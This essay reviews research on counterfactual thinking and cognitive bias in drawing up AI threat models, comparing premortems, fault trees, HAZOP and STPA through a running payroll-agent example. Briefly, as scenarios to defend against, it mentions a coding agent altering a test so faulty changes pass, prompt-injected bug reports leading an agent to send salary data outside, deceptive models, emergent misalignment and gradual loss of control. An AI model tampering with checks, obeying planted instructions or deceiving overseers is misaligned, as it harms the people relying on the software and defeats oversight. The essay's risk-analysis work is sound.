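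Critics reply that people who have just failed and are about to try again often don't think of things they could change, even though they should if preparation were the main purpose. Petrocelli and colleagues (2012) argue that imagining changes to the problem rather than to one's own behaviour makes useful changes less likely. They also found that even counterfactuals about things people can control can do harm. Students who thought about how they could have answered a practice exam question correctly ("If I had read the answer choices more thoroughly") were less likely to study that topic afterwards, perhaps because they felt they already knew the material.

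Supporters of functional theory have responded that the laboratory tasks were too simple. Someone with 30 seconds to multiply large numbers has few strategies to choose from, so wishing for a calculator is unsurprising. Bogani designed a video game to answer this objection. Players fired 12 shots at a moving target, allowing for its speed and size, the wind and some obstacles, and they could see the settings for each shot. They then completed the sentence "My score would have been higher, if only...".

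Of 300 players, 58% changed something uncontrollable and 36% something controllable. But the objection was partly right, because the balance depended heavily on difficulty. In the easy version, 51% made controllable changes and 40% made uncontrollable ones, compared with 17% and 79% in the hard version. Players who made uncontrollable changes were about as likely to mention their own abilities ("if only I had better hand-eye coordination") as features of the game, which would be odd if they were mainly trying to avoid blame.

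Bogani then had about 500 people play twice, with two-thirds of them writing a counterfactual in between. The average score rose by about 7 points among those who wrote a controllable counterfactual, 4 among those who wrote an uncontrollable one, and 7 among those who wrote nothing. After allowing for first-round scores and other differences, Bogani found no reliable benefit from writing a counterfactual. Players who wished they had taken more time slowed down in the second round by an average of 0.3 seconds a shot, while those who wrote nothing sped up by 0.4 seconds. The thought may have changed how they played, but they didn't improve more than the others.

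The instructions people are given seem to strongly affect what they imagine. In an experiment with American adults who had just failed a 15-second reasoning puzzle, only 15% of first answers to the usual "would have been better" question changed something controllable. The figure was 72% when the instructions asked for counterfactuals that would help the person do better next time, and 68% when they asked for ones that would help someone else. Both were close to the 79% for people who imagined the next attempt. People could evidently think of controllable changes, but most didn't unless asked for useful ones.

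This is a problem for the claim that counterfactual thinking is mainly for preparation, though such thinking could still prepare people when they use it that way. Bogani suggests that people are usually trying to work out which factor made the most difference. Knowing this can be useful even if they can't control that factor. Pighin and colleagues point out that a player who wishes the other person had cooperated may learn to expect less cooperation in the next game. Similarly, the payroll company can't control what attackers write in bug reports, but thinking about it could lead the company to restrict what the agent may do after reading one.

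### What comes to mind about the future

Other studies examine what people imagine when nothing has gone wrong and nobody has asked them to change anything. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, found that imagined futures are more typical than remembered or imagined pasts. In one experiment, 56 students imagined either having met three homeless people in the past year or meeting three in the next. Those imagining the future described people who were more alike (4.38 against 3.64 on a seven-point scale) and closer to the "average homeless person" (4.65 against 3.97).

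In a second experiment, about ordering pizza, future occasions were also more alike than past ones, but the difference in typicality was small enough to be chance. In a third, students preferred abstract descriptions of actions 73% of the time for future actions and 62% for past ones. For making a list, for example, the abstract description was "getting organized" rather than "writing things down."

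Finally, 38 students drew a tropical vacation set either a year ago or a year ahead. Another 21 people, who didn't know the drawings were set at different times, looked at pairs of them and picked the future one as more typical 59% of the time. The published test statistic for this result (25.33) appears to come from comparing 59% with zero rather than with 50%, the rate expected by chance. Comparing it with 50% gives a statistic of about 3.8, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

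If threat modelling works the same way, a writer asked for ten scenarios might produce ten versions of a stock AI failure, with few of the odd local details typical of real incidents. This is a guess, because Kane and colleagues asked about everyday events, not failures. They also report that 63 students found it easier to think of their next visit to the dentist than to recall their last. According to the simulation heuristic, a typical future that comes to mind easily may also seem more likely than it is.

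One advantage of looking ahead is that people pay more attention to upcoming events and quickly lose interest once they have passed, according to a University of Colorado Boulder article (2025) about a review that Van Boven worked on.

*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2020) studied the first possibilities people think of when they have no particular goal. For everyday behaviours, the first quantity that came to mind tended to combine what people considered average with what they considered ideal. The chance of thinking of a given value was roughly proportional to how common it was multiplied by a weight for how good it was. Failures are usually rare and always unwelcome, so they would be unlikely to come to mind this way. But a threat modeller has a goal, and asking "how could this go wrong?" may be enough to change what comes to mind.

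In *How We Know What Not to Think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) argue that people ordinarily consider only a small set of possible actions, favouring those that are likely and valuable. Phillips and Cushman had earlier found that adults were more likely to call immoral or irrational acts impossible when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to reflect. This suggests that people leave such acts out at first but can add them later.

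Young children go further and often treat improbable events as impossible. In *Improbable or Impossible?*, Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked children aged four to eight whether various extraordinary events could happen in real life. The children agreed with adults about the impossible events, but often also ruled out events that adults considered merely improbable. Shtulman and Carey suggest that children who can't imagine how something could happen take this as evidence that it can't. An adult who dismisses a failure scenario because they can't think how it would happen is making a similar inference, although experts with time to think may do so much less often.

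The table shows the evidence for each pattern by tense and by role. Participants experienced the event themselves, and outsiders read about it or watched it. "Missing" means that no study described so far tested the pattern directly.

| Pattern | Past events | Future events | Participants | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionality effect | Supports, mostly from readers | Missing; typical imagined futures are only indirect evidence | Reverses soon after a failure | Supports for readers |
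| Controllability effect | Supports for readers repairing a bad outcome; reverses for participants | Supports for participants; missing for outsiders | Reverses looking back at a recent task; supports looking ahead | Supports when readers repair a bad outcome; reverses for observers and when readers spoil a good outcome |
| Action effect | Supports, but can reverse when people expect action | Missing; vaccine decisions are indirect support | Reverses soon after a failure | Supports for readers |
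| Temporal order effect | Supports for independent events; reverses in causal chains | Missing | Unclear: players changed the choice they learned about last, but it was also outside their control | Supports in the coin game; readers of the chocolate games often changed the choice mentioned first |
| Preference for better outcomes | Supports | Missing | Reverses among tsunami survivors | Supports in the card-game study |

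## Drawing up the failure scenarios for a threat model

Most of the patterns in the table have not been tested for future events, so any prediction about threat models is tentative. But building a threat model involves recognisable steps, and considering how each pattern would affect each step gives predictions specific enough to check.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts established engineering methods to AI. The paper comes from SaferAI, which also produced the evaluation of company safety frameworks. It divides risk modeling into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a hazard (a source of harm) to the harm, and risk estimation, which judges how likely and severe those steps are. A well-formed scenario includes the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points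 where safeguards could succeed or fail, and the final harm.

The bug-report scenario for the payroll agent has most of these parts. The hazard is an attacker's hidden instructions, the necessary condition is that the agent reads reports from outside the company, and the safeguard is the engineer's review. But the scenario ends with salary data on an outside server and leaves out who gets hurt and how. Touzet and colleagues find a similar gap in published AI scenarios, which don't usually cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

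### Setting the boundary

An analyst has to decide what counts as the system before listing its hazards. For the payroll agent, the narrowest choice is the language model alone. A wider one adds the automated tests, the engineer and the release system. A still wider one adds the customers who rely on the software and the managers who let the agent start releases.

If threat modellers take long-standing arrangements for granted, as norm theory suggests, they will tend to leave them outside the boundary. They might leave out the managers' decision, which nobody has revisited for months, or the tests. The document's wording may show what they have taken for granted. A modeller who writes "the agent's changes must pass the automated tests" is taking the tests for granted, while one who writes "the automated tests cover 14 of the 19 payment types" is treating them as something that could fail.

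A team may also draw the boundary too narrowly by including only what it controls. People planning their own next attempt at a task mostly thought of things they could change. Similarly, the payroll team might include what it runs and leave out the company that trains the model, even though an update from that company could change the agent's behaviour overnight. If the team that wrote the document owns every component in it, that is a reason to suspect the boundary is too narrow.

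Some narrowing comes from vocabulary rather than imagination. Touzet and colleagues use "threat modeling" for risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. A security team that uses the term in its usual sense will leave the double payment off its list.

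### Naming the hazards

Engineers list hazards in several ways. In a preliminary hazard analysis, they use checklists and expert judgment early in the design to identify broad areas of concern. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the components one at a time and ask how each could fail, why, and what would happen if it did.

A writer who simply asks how the agent could go wrong has to imagine an uphill change, meaning one that adds something unusual to the normal course of events. If Kahneman and Tversky guessed correctly, the writer will tend to choose a dramatic change, such as an attacker or an agent with a hidden goal, and will probably miss failures in routine use. For example, the agent might misunderstand a rule and round overtime pay down slightly on every payslip, starting with its first release. Nothing unusual happens on any particular day, so there is no event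 to build a story around. To check for this gap, the writer can cross out every hazard that depends on an unusual event and see whether any are left.

Because of the action effect, people may think of deliberate acts more easily than omissions. For example, "the agent inserts a security hole" may come to mind before "nobody writes a test for the new payment type." But this pattern can reverse when people expect action, as it did with the football coaches. Reviewing changes is the engineer's job, so people may think of a skipped review quite easily. They are probably most likely to overlook omissions that were nobody's job, such as a test no one was asked to write.

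Touzet and colleagues give an AI example for each of six basic techniques, which allows a very small check of the predictions. Five of the examples involve people with bad intentions or an AI system working against its developers, including an election disinformation campaign, a phishing scheme and a deceptive model. Only one, about a system for allocating public services, centres on harm from ordinary operation, such as unfair decisions caused by biased training data. That fits the prediction about dramatic triggers. The examples fit the prediction about omissions less well, because two of the five dramatic ones include an omission. In one, a developer releases a model without sufficient safeguards, and in the other, a human override comes too late. Six examples from a paper about catastrophic risk are weak evidence, and the paper's subject may explain the drama.

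### Tracing the paths

An event tree starts with one initiating event and works forwards, branching at each safeguard depending on whether it succeeds or fails. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to the events that could produce it, joining causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough.

Suppose the harm is that the payroll software pays thousands of people the wrong amount. In a simple fault tree, this requires a faulty change, tests that miss it and an engineer who approves it, and each of these can come about in more than one way:

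- The change is faulty because an attacker planted instructions, because the agent misread a request, or because hundreds of small edits have gradually made the code inconsistent.
- The tests miss it because none of them covers that payment type, or because the agent altered one.
- The engineer approves it because of time pressure, or because they don't know that part of the code.

Taking one cause from each line gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm. A writer who forgets the gradual build-up of edits loses 4 of the 12. Forgetting an omission, the missing test, removes half of them before anyone has estimated a probability, because it is one of only two ways the tests can fail. A line with only one cause is a good place to look for missing causes.

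The temporal order effect is little help here, because it applies to independent events and a scenario is a causal chain. The direction in which the writer works may matter more. Someone building a fault tree works backward from the failure, so they reach the engineer's approval well before anything that happened months earlier, and they may stop once the explanation seems good enough. If every path begins on the day of the release, the writer has probably stopped too soon.

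Failures that accumulate slowly are hard to represent even for a writer who thinks of them. For example, the agent might propose a few more changes each month while the engineers read each one a little less carefully, until after a year they approve most of them at a glance. No single step is a failure, and an event tree, which branches on success or failure, has no natural place for a safeguard that works slightly less well every month. Chin matches traditional methods to linear causal paths and recommends a different one, built around control and feedback, for paths with feedback loops and cascading effects. A list without slow failures may therefore reflect the diagram the team used as much as what its members could imagine.

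Other paths are missing because nobody knows that they exist. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts their finding that training GPT-4o further on only insecure code led it to give harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming. A payroll team that listed "the agent learns from flawed code" as a hazard would most naturally have expected it to lead to more flawed code. If the team had missed the wider effect before 2025, the reason would have been that it didn't know about the causal link, not that it neglected a possibility it could have worked out from what it already knew.

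*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds that models with almost the same overall rate of misaligned answers can differ substantially in which behaviours make up that rate. A single entry such as "the agent becomes misaligned" could therefore cover several paths that need different safeguards.

### Choosing which paths to develop

A real fault tree can have far more than 12 combinations, too many for any team to write up. Touzet and colleagues recommend starting with the scenarios that probably contribute most to the overall risk. An extended version of the component-by-component method helps a team choose them by scoring each failure on its severity, likelihood and ease of detection.

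These scores still depend on judgment. Touzet and colleagues warn that the availability heuristic could lead an expert to give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure because it comes to mind easily. Developing a scenario also makes it easier to imagine, and the simulation heuristic suggests that this can make it seem more likely. If the payroll team writes two pages about the attacker and one line about overtime, the attacker may seem more likely at the next review partly because of those two pages.

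Nobody outside the team can spot this kind of error unless the team records what it left out and why. Companies seldom do this in their published frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 9 of the 12 companies assessed monitor between two and four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they excluded, and no company scored above 10% for having a process to identify new areas of risk. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways. The evaluation covers only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

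Cohere does explain why it excludes risks from AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves. Part of its reason is that studies of these risks often lack "clear theoretical threat models". This is a little like the children in Shtulman and Carey's study ruling out what they couldn't imagine. It is also a defensible position on how much evidence a company should require before acting, and the published wording doesn't show which reasoning Cohere used.

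### What members of the public name

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test of what comes to mind. The researchers surveyed 960 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, most of them based on reported incidents. In one, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes.

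About half the participants read only that much and described something that could "go wrong involving GenAI". The others also read what did go wrong (the recipe included a cereal containing nuts) and rated how likely something similar was in the real world. Li and colleagues designed the scenarios to cover 12 types of failure evenly, from false statements to problems with how developers collect data.

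The answers to the open question were much less evenly distributed. Poor or unsatisfactory output appeared in 27.8% of them and hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, in 26.7%. Participants rarely mentioned problematic data collection, developers being unclear about a system's limits, or uses the developers hadn't anticipated. Li and colleagues conclude that people are widely aware of failures they can see in a system's output but often unaware of those that come from earlier decisions about design and release.

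The final step before the harm seems to have kept participants from thinking of earlier ones. A faulty answer is the last thing the system does before the harm, while decisions about training data come long before it. But the survey results also fit simpler explanations. Users see a chatbot's output every day but never its training data. The question also asked about AI in particular, which may be why participants mostly named the chatbot's mistakes and not their own.

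Li and colleagues point out several limits of their study. Among participants, 93% had used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center study. The recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people interested in it. Most scenarios also cast the participant as Waso's user, which may have made it harder to think of users as a source of harm. The researchers had to replace 20 participants because of an error in one scenario, so they don't claim that the sample represents the country.

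The survey's evidence on the simulation heuristic is also mixed. The heuristic implies that the failures people name most often should be the ones they consider most likely. But participants mostly named faulty outputs, while those who read about a failure tended to rate failures in how people use AI as more likely. For example, everyone who read about students handing in essays written by Waso thought this was very likely. The comparison is loose because different people named and rated the failures. Li and colleagues also attribute part of the mismatch to the design of the scenarios.

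Another result fits the heuristic better. Participants thought most of the failures and harms in the survey were likely. In an earlier study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, which asked about risks without telling a story, people thought most of them were unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that the concrete scenarios explain the difference. The two studies differed in other ways, but a threat modeller should still expect a scenario to seem more likely once it has characters and a setting.

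### What published lists contain

Members of the public don't write threat models, so lists compiled by specialists are a more relevant test. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected the risks named in existing classifications of AI risk. The version from March 2026 contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Of these, 1,480 gave enough information to classify by cause, intent and timing:

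| Question | Share of classified risks |
|---|---|
| What causes it? | AI system 42%, humans 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear about 30% |
| When does it occur? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, both or unclear 25% |

The even split on intent is weak evidence against a simple version of the prediction that deliberate acts crowd out everything else, because the categories don't correspond to the patterns. "Intentional" means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal, which could be dramatic or routine. The causes are all decisions or actions, so there is no category for an omitted check. Timing refers to when a risk occurs, not where the writer began tracing it.

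The figures are also counts of mentions, so a risk that appears in 20 documents can add 20 entries. A single reviewer classified each entry, following the original wording, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way.

The gap between 62% and 13% is the most noticeable imbalance. Slattery and colleagues say it may deserve attention, because too much focus on what happens after deployment could hide dangers from development. They add that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which their review doesn't measure.

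Records of actual incidents lean even further than the published lists toward failures after deployment. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident timeline, no more than a few percent of reported incidents in any year happened before deployment. But incident reports are biased too. Booth (2026), in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, and journalists are less likely to hear about a failure inside a laboratory than one that affects customers.

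The repository gives clearer evidence that individual lists are incomplete. Slattery and colleagues divide the risks into 24 subdomains, and the average document covers 8 of them. Only 7% of the documents include risks from several AI systems interacting. A team that relied on one of these documents would probably find nothing in it about the payroll agent exchanging code with a customer's agent. This omission may simply be because the risk is new, since most of the documents focus on language models and not on agents.

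### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes, which happen abruptly, from accumulative ones, which build up through many smaller harms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people would correct a slow decline in time. People who prioritize sudden catastrophes can argue that society would have years to respond to a gradual loss of influence, but no second chance after an abrupt takeover. Others can reply that each step of the decline may look reasonable or profitable, and that reversing course gets harder as people come to depend on the systems. The payroll company could face a small version of this problem if, after two years of approving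 the agent's changes at a glance, none of its engineers understood the code well enough to take over.

Chin models sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. AI developers typically test for capabilities relevant to sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chin added gradual loss of control partly because people increasingly regard it as a credible threat.

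Kahneman and Tversky's guess about slow changes would predict the developers' emphasis, but practical reasons could also explain it. A developer can test a single model for dangerous skills before releasing it, but no obvious test of one model would reveal whether society will slowly come to depend on thousands of them.

### Other reasons for a lopsided list

Eliezer Yudkowsky reviewed more than a dozen cognitive biases that could distort judgments about catastrophic risks. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, extend that work to developers, policymakers and the public. They suggest, for example, that a product team might set its safety goals around a few obvious harms and miss the rest. They also point out that availability can push judgments either way. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the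 danger, while people may underestimate it because nobody can remember a human extinction. Their article reviews research from other fields and proposes studies, but it reports no measurements from AI safety work.

Direct experience is probably the best explanation for Li and colleagues' results. Most of their participants used chatbots and named the failures that chatbot users encounter. People who didn't use generative AI were more likely to mention problematic data collection, although concern about data collection may be one of their reasons for avoiding it. Teams with different experiences should therefore produce different threat models for the same agent. Engineers who have been through a cyberattack would list attackers first, while engineers who have been through a botched release would list missing tests.

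News coverage is a weaker explanation for which failures people name, because malicious use is common in reported incidents but participants rarely brought it up. Coverage may have more effect on which failures people consider likely, and Li and colleagues suggest it as a reason for the high ratings of failures in how people use AI. If so, its influence may be changing, because the share of reported incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

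Fiction could explain why a writer thinks of a scheming agent before a careless one, since many films are about machines that rebel and very few are about machines that miscalculate overtime. None of the studies here measured what participants had watched or read, so they do not test this explanation.

Expertise could widen a list of scenarios, because specialists know about failures that users never see, or narrow it, because they may keep returning to a single field. A security engineer will think of attackers and a payroll accountant will think of tax rules, so the balance of the list depends partly on who draws it up. Experts also don't always agree on how to classify a failure. Li and colleagues showed each of 24 scenarios to four specialists in responsible AI, and in three cases at least two specialists disagreed with the intended classification.

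Finally, the writers may have left some scenarios out on purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for the risks they include, such as being plausible, measurable, severe, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A company using that last criterion will leave out slow harms that it could remedy later, so their absence isn't evidence that its staff failed to imagine them. If slow but permanent harms are missing too, the company needs another reason, perhaps that it can't measure them, because the criterion doesn't exclude them.

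A list full of attackers, deliberate acts and sudden disasters is therefore weak evidence of a mutability bias, since several of these explanations predict much the same list. The Mr. Jones experiment avoided this problem by varying which detail was unusual. Researchers could similarly tell half of a group of safety engineers that this month's release of the payroll agent will go out on an unusual day, and the other half that it will go out on the usual day from an unusual office, then ask both groups how it could fail.

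If the scenarios varied with the unusual detail, differences in experience, reading or expertise probably wouldn't explain it, because random assignment would tend to balance them between the groups. The details would have to be unusual without adding risk. A new reviewer, for instance, would be a poor choice, because someone who doesn't know the code is more likely to miss a mistake.

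## Methods for finding scenarios the first list missed

A team can try to extend a lopsided list without knowing why it is lopsided, by asking the same question in a different form. In a premortem, people assume the system has failed and explain how. With category prompts, they consider the system one part at a time. Both methods tend to produce more items, but it is less clear whether they produce the ones people usually overlook, because most of the studies didn't measure that.

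### Running a premortem

Klein (2007) described the premortem for a business audience in *Performing a Project Premortem*. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been recorded. The project manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

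In a premortem, reviewers assume that the failure has already happened and explain what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. This way, nobody has to argue first that failure is possible. Psychologists call this way of thinking *prospective hindsight*.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide by contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, gives more detailed instructions. The facilitator describes a failure so bad that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. People then write in silence for up to 20 minutes, so that the most talkative members don't set the direction. The facilitator moves on when less than a fifth of the group is still writing. The guide also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

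Klein's examples suggest that much of the benefit comes from getting people to speak up. In one session, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said that military planning software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In another session, an executive pointed out that the team had too little time to prepare for a company review, a problem nobody had raised in 90 minutes of discussion.

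In both cases somebody in the room already knew about the problem. A premortem could be very good at drawing out what people already know and still do little to reveal failures that nobody has imagined. A count of risks would not separate known problems from newly imagined ones, and only the newly imagined ones bear on mutability.

### What the 30% figure measured

Klein's article cites one study, a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Klein, the experiment found that prospective hindsight raises the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

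Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues found something narrower. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the result doesn't show how many were correct.

Suppose an engineer who would have listed ten ways for the payroll agent to fail lists thirteen after a premortem. That counts as a 30% gain whether the extra three are a missing test, an unread warning and a misunderstood tax rule, or just three more versions of the attacker with a bug report.

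The stronger version of the claim has spread anyway. EFCOG's guide cites Klein's article and says studies have shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

### Confidence, quality and performance

Premortems are much more popular than the evidence for them suggests. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, found 278,000 web pages about them but wrote that five studies made up most of the research since Klein's article.

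One of the five tested whether a premortem makes people less sure of a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Some did a premortem, and others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or did none of these. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students went on to propose solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

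*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports a similar result with 53 students and a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the premortem in groups lost about as much confidence as those who did it alone.

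Lower confidence is useful if a team is too sure of itself. But it is a poor measure of a threat model's quality, because someone can lose confidence in a plan after thinking of one vivid but unlikely disaster.

Better evidence comes from a 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues that compared the method with brainstorming. As Collins describes it, the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two methods. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

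A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. A risk had to score above 70 for both creativity and plausibility to count as a "quality" risk. The premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and suggested better changes to the plan.

The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against what had happened. The project had run into several "black swans", meaning serious risks that were hard to predict, and the premortem teams found more of them than the brainstorming teams did. Of the premortem studies, this one comes closest to measuring whether the method finds what people miss. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the research, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

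The result still comes from a single example, a torpedo. The 101 participants also worked in teams of four to six, so there were only 17 to 25 teams, which is a small sample for comparing what teams produce.

Dickinson also describes an experiment in which a premortem helped 111 auditors at a large accounting firm come up with more and better fraud risks. Fraud is by definition something a person does, so the experiment doesn't show whether a premortem would help people think of failures to act.

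*Premortem light*, a 2016 talk at Michigan Technological University, describes a test in which 48 army officer cadets worked in small teams on six outdoor challenges. Each team checked its plan with a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and used its normal method for the other half. *Premortem light* reports that teams made better plans, made fewer errors and fixated less on one approach when they used the premortem, without taking more time overall. Because every team used both methods, differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. However, the cadets could tell within minutes whether a plan had worked, which might take a payroll team a year.

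### Blaming the weather

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) is the largest set of studies and the least favourable to premortems. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set a health goal (615) or solved anagrams (85). Some then imagined having done badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined having done well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

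The premortem reduced confidence, as in the earlier experiments, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. Participants who had done a premortem were no more likely to use an opportunity to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

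The work appeared in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings, and there seems to be no journal version. A poster summarises the studies but gives few of the numbers, so it is hard to judge how large the shift towards outside causes was.

Gandhi and colleagues describe that shift as a self-serving bias. Another possible explanation is that a premortem makes people think as if they were looking back, and people mention fewer things they could control when they look back.

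Outside causes can be valid. A player's injury can ruin a basketball prediction, and the person making the prediction can't prevent it. In threat modeling, a shift towards outside causes could even help a team that has drawn the system's boundary too tightly around its own work. But the payroll engineers might list many attackers, suppliers and careless customers while leaving out their own mistakes, such as a test they never wrote.

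A more worrying finding is that teams may not act on the failures they foresee. Imagining a scenario protects people only if it leads to a safeguard. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

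Dickinson describes a study of 187 undergraduates in which teams did take steps to improve their results after a premortem. The results may differ because the undergraduates had more at stake. They had to work with their teams for a whole semester, while Gandhi and colleagues studied individuals who had signed up online.

### Sorting the possible causes

Naming several types of cause is a simple way to keep a premortem from drifting towards one type. MITRE (2019), a US research organisation, offers a form on which a team describes the failure in vivid detail before discussing causes. The team then considers "action, inaction, assumptions, priorities, distractions, people, organizations, and processes". The word "inaction" directly prompts the team to consider omissions.

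Considering each part of a system separately can also help people find scenarios they missed. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe a project to lend tablets through libraries so that people with little computer experience can video-call a tutor. The six team members held one premortem on the tutoring session and another on borrowing and returning the tablet. In about an hour and a half, they listed 30 failures and 33 solutions, of which 15 were new to everyone on the team.

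Several of the failures were undramatic omissions: no tutor logs on, the library doesn't record who borrowed the tablet, or a tutor never writes up the session. So a premortem can find such failures, at least when it covers each stage separately. Without a comparison group, the team can't know how many of the 30 it would have found without the premortem. Bettin and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee a complete list. For dangerous systems, they recommend it only alongside more deliberate methods, and suggest combining people's own ideas with an existing list of risk types.

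EFCOG's records give a rough idea of how much a second, more structured look can add. They cover 39 premortems, most for projects at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The sessions took about three hours and produced between 11 and 60 risks each, with an average of 32. Project teams later went through each element of the work in turn, such as design, permits or testing, often with lists of topics to consider.

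Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 came from premortems and 112 from these later reviews. If the teams had stopped after the premortems, they would have missed at least 26% of the 425. The two methods found similar proportions of severe, moderate and low risks.

The figures don't show which method is better, because the premortem went first and so picked up the obvious risks, while the people doing the later reviews knew more about the project. EFCOG claims that premortems find risks "far more efficiently" than other techniques, but nobody tested this by giving similar teams the same amount of time with another method.

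### Guide words and control actions

Chemical engineers developed one of the best-known systems of prompts, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a process into parts and writes down how each part should work. It then applies a set of guide words to each description: *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. Many versions add words about timing, such as *early* and *late*. For a coolant pipe, *no* suggests a blocked pipe and *reverse* suggests coolant flowing backwards. The team asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and which safeguards exist.

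The guide words make people consider horizontal and uphill changes they might not think of on their own. A team applies "late" to every step, even one that is hard to imagine happening late. Kahneman and Tversky's readers never imagined Mr. Jones arriving three seconds earlier, but a HAZOP team reviewing his journey would have had to consider him reaching the junction early or late.

Applying every guide word to every step is tedious. A process with 12 steps and nine guide words produces 108 combinations, many of them meaningless, and a bored team may dismiss the few that matter without examining them properly.

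System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, begins with control instead of parts. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, which commands it can give and what information it gets back. For each command, they ask when it could be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
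- Someone gives it when it causes harm.
- Someone gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

The first of these puts omissions at the top of the list for every command. That should counter the action effect, because the analysts have to consider, before they move on, what happens if nobody acts.

The engineer's order to pause the agent is one command in the payroll company's system. It would be unsafe not to pause the agent after customers report errors, or to pause it halfway through a release, which could leave some customers on the old version and others on the new one. The analysts then ask why either might happen. Perhaps the engineer doesn't pause the agent because complaints go to the support desk, which has no routine for passing them on. A list of the agent's own mistakes would not have included the support desk.

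Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2014), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication*, tested a much simpler set of prompts with construction crews, who looked for hazards by type of energy, such as gravity, motion, electricity, pressure, heat and chemicals. Electricity and falling objects come to mind easily on a building site, but stored pressure may not. Crews recognised more of the hazards in their work after the training than before it. They started the training at different times, so a change that affected all the crews at once is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the crews also got a programme for improving their safety meetings, so the prompts may not account for all of the improvement.

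The clearest measurements of what people leave out come from research on lists of objectives rather than failure scenarios. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, such as choosing an internship. Participants then marked every objective on a longer list that was relevant to them. They had left nearly half of the marked objectives off their own lists, and they rated the missing ones as about as important as those they had thought of.

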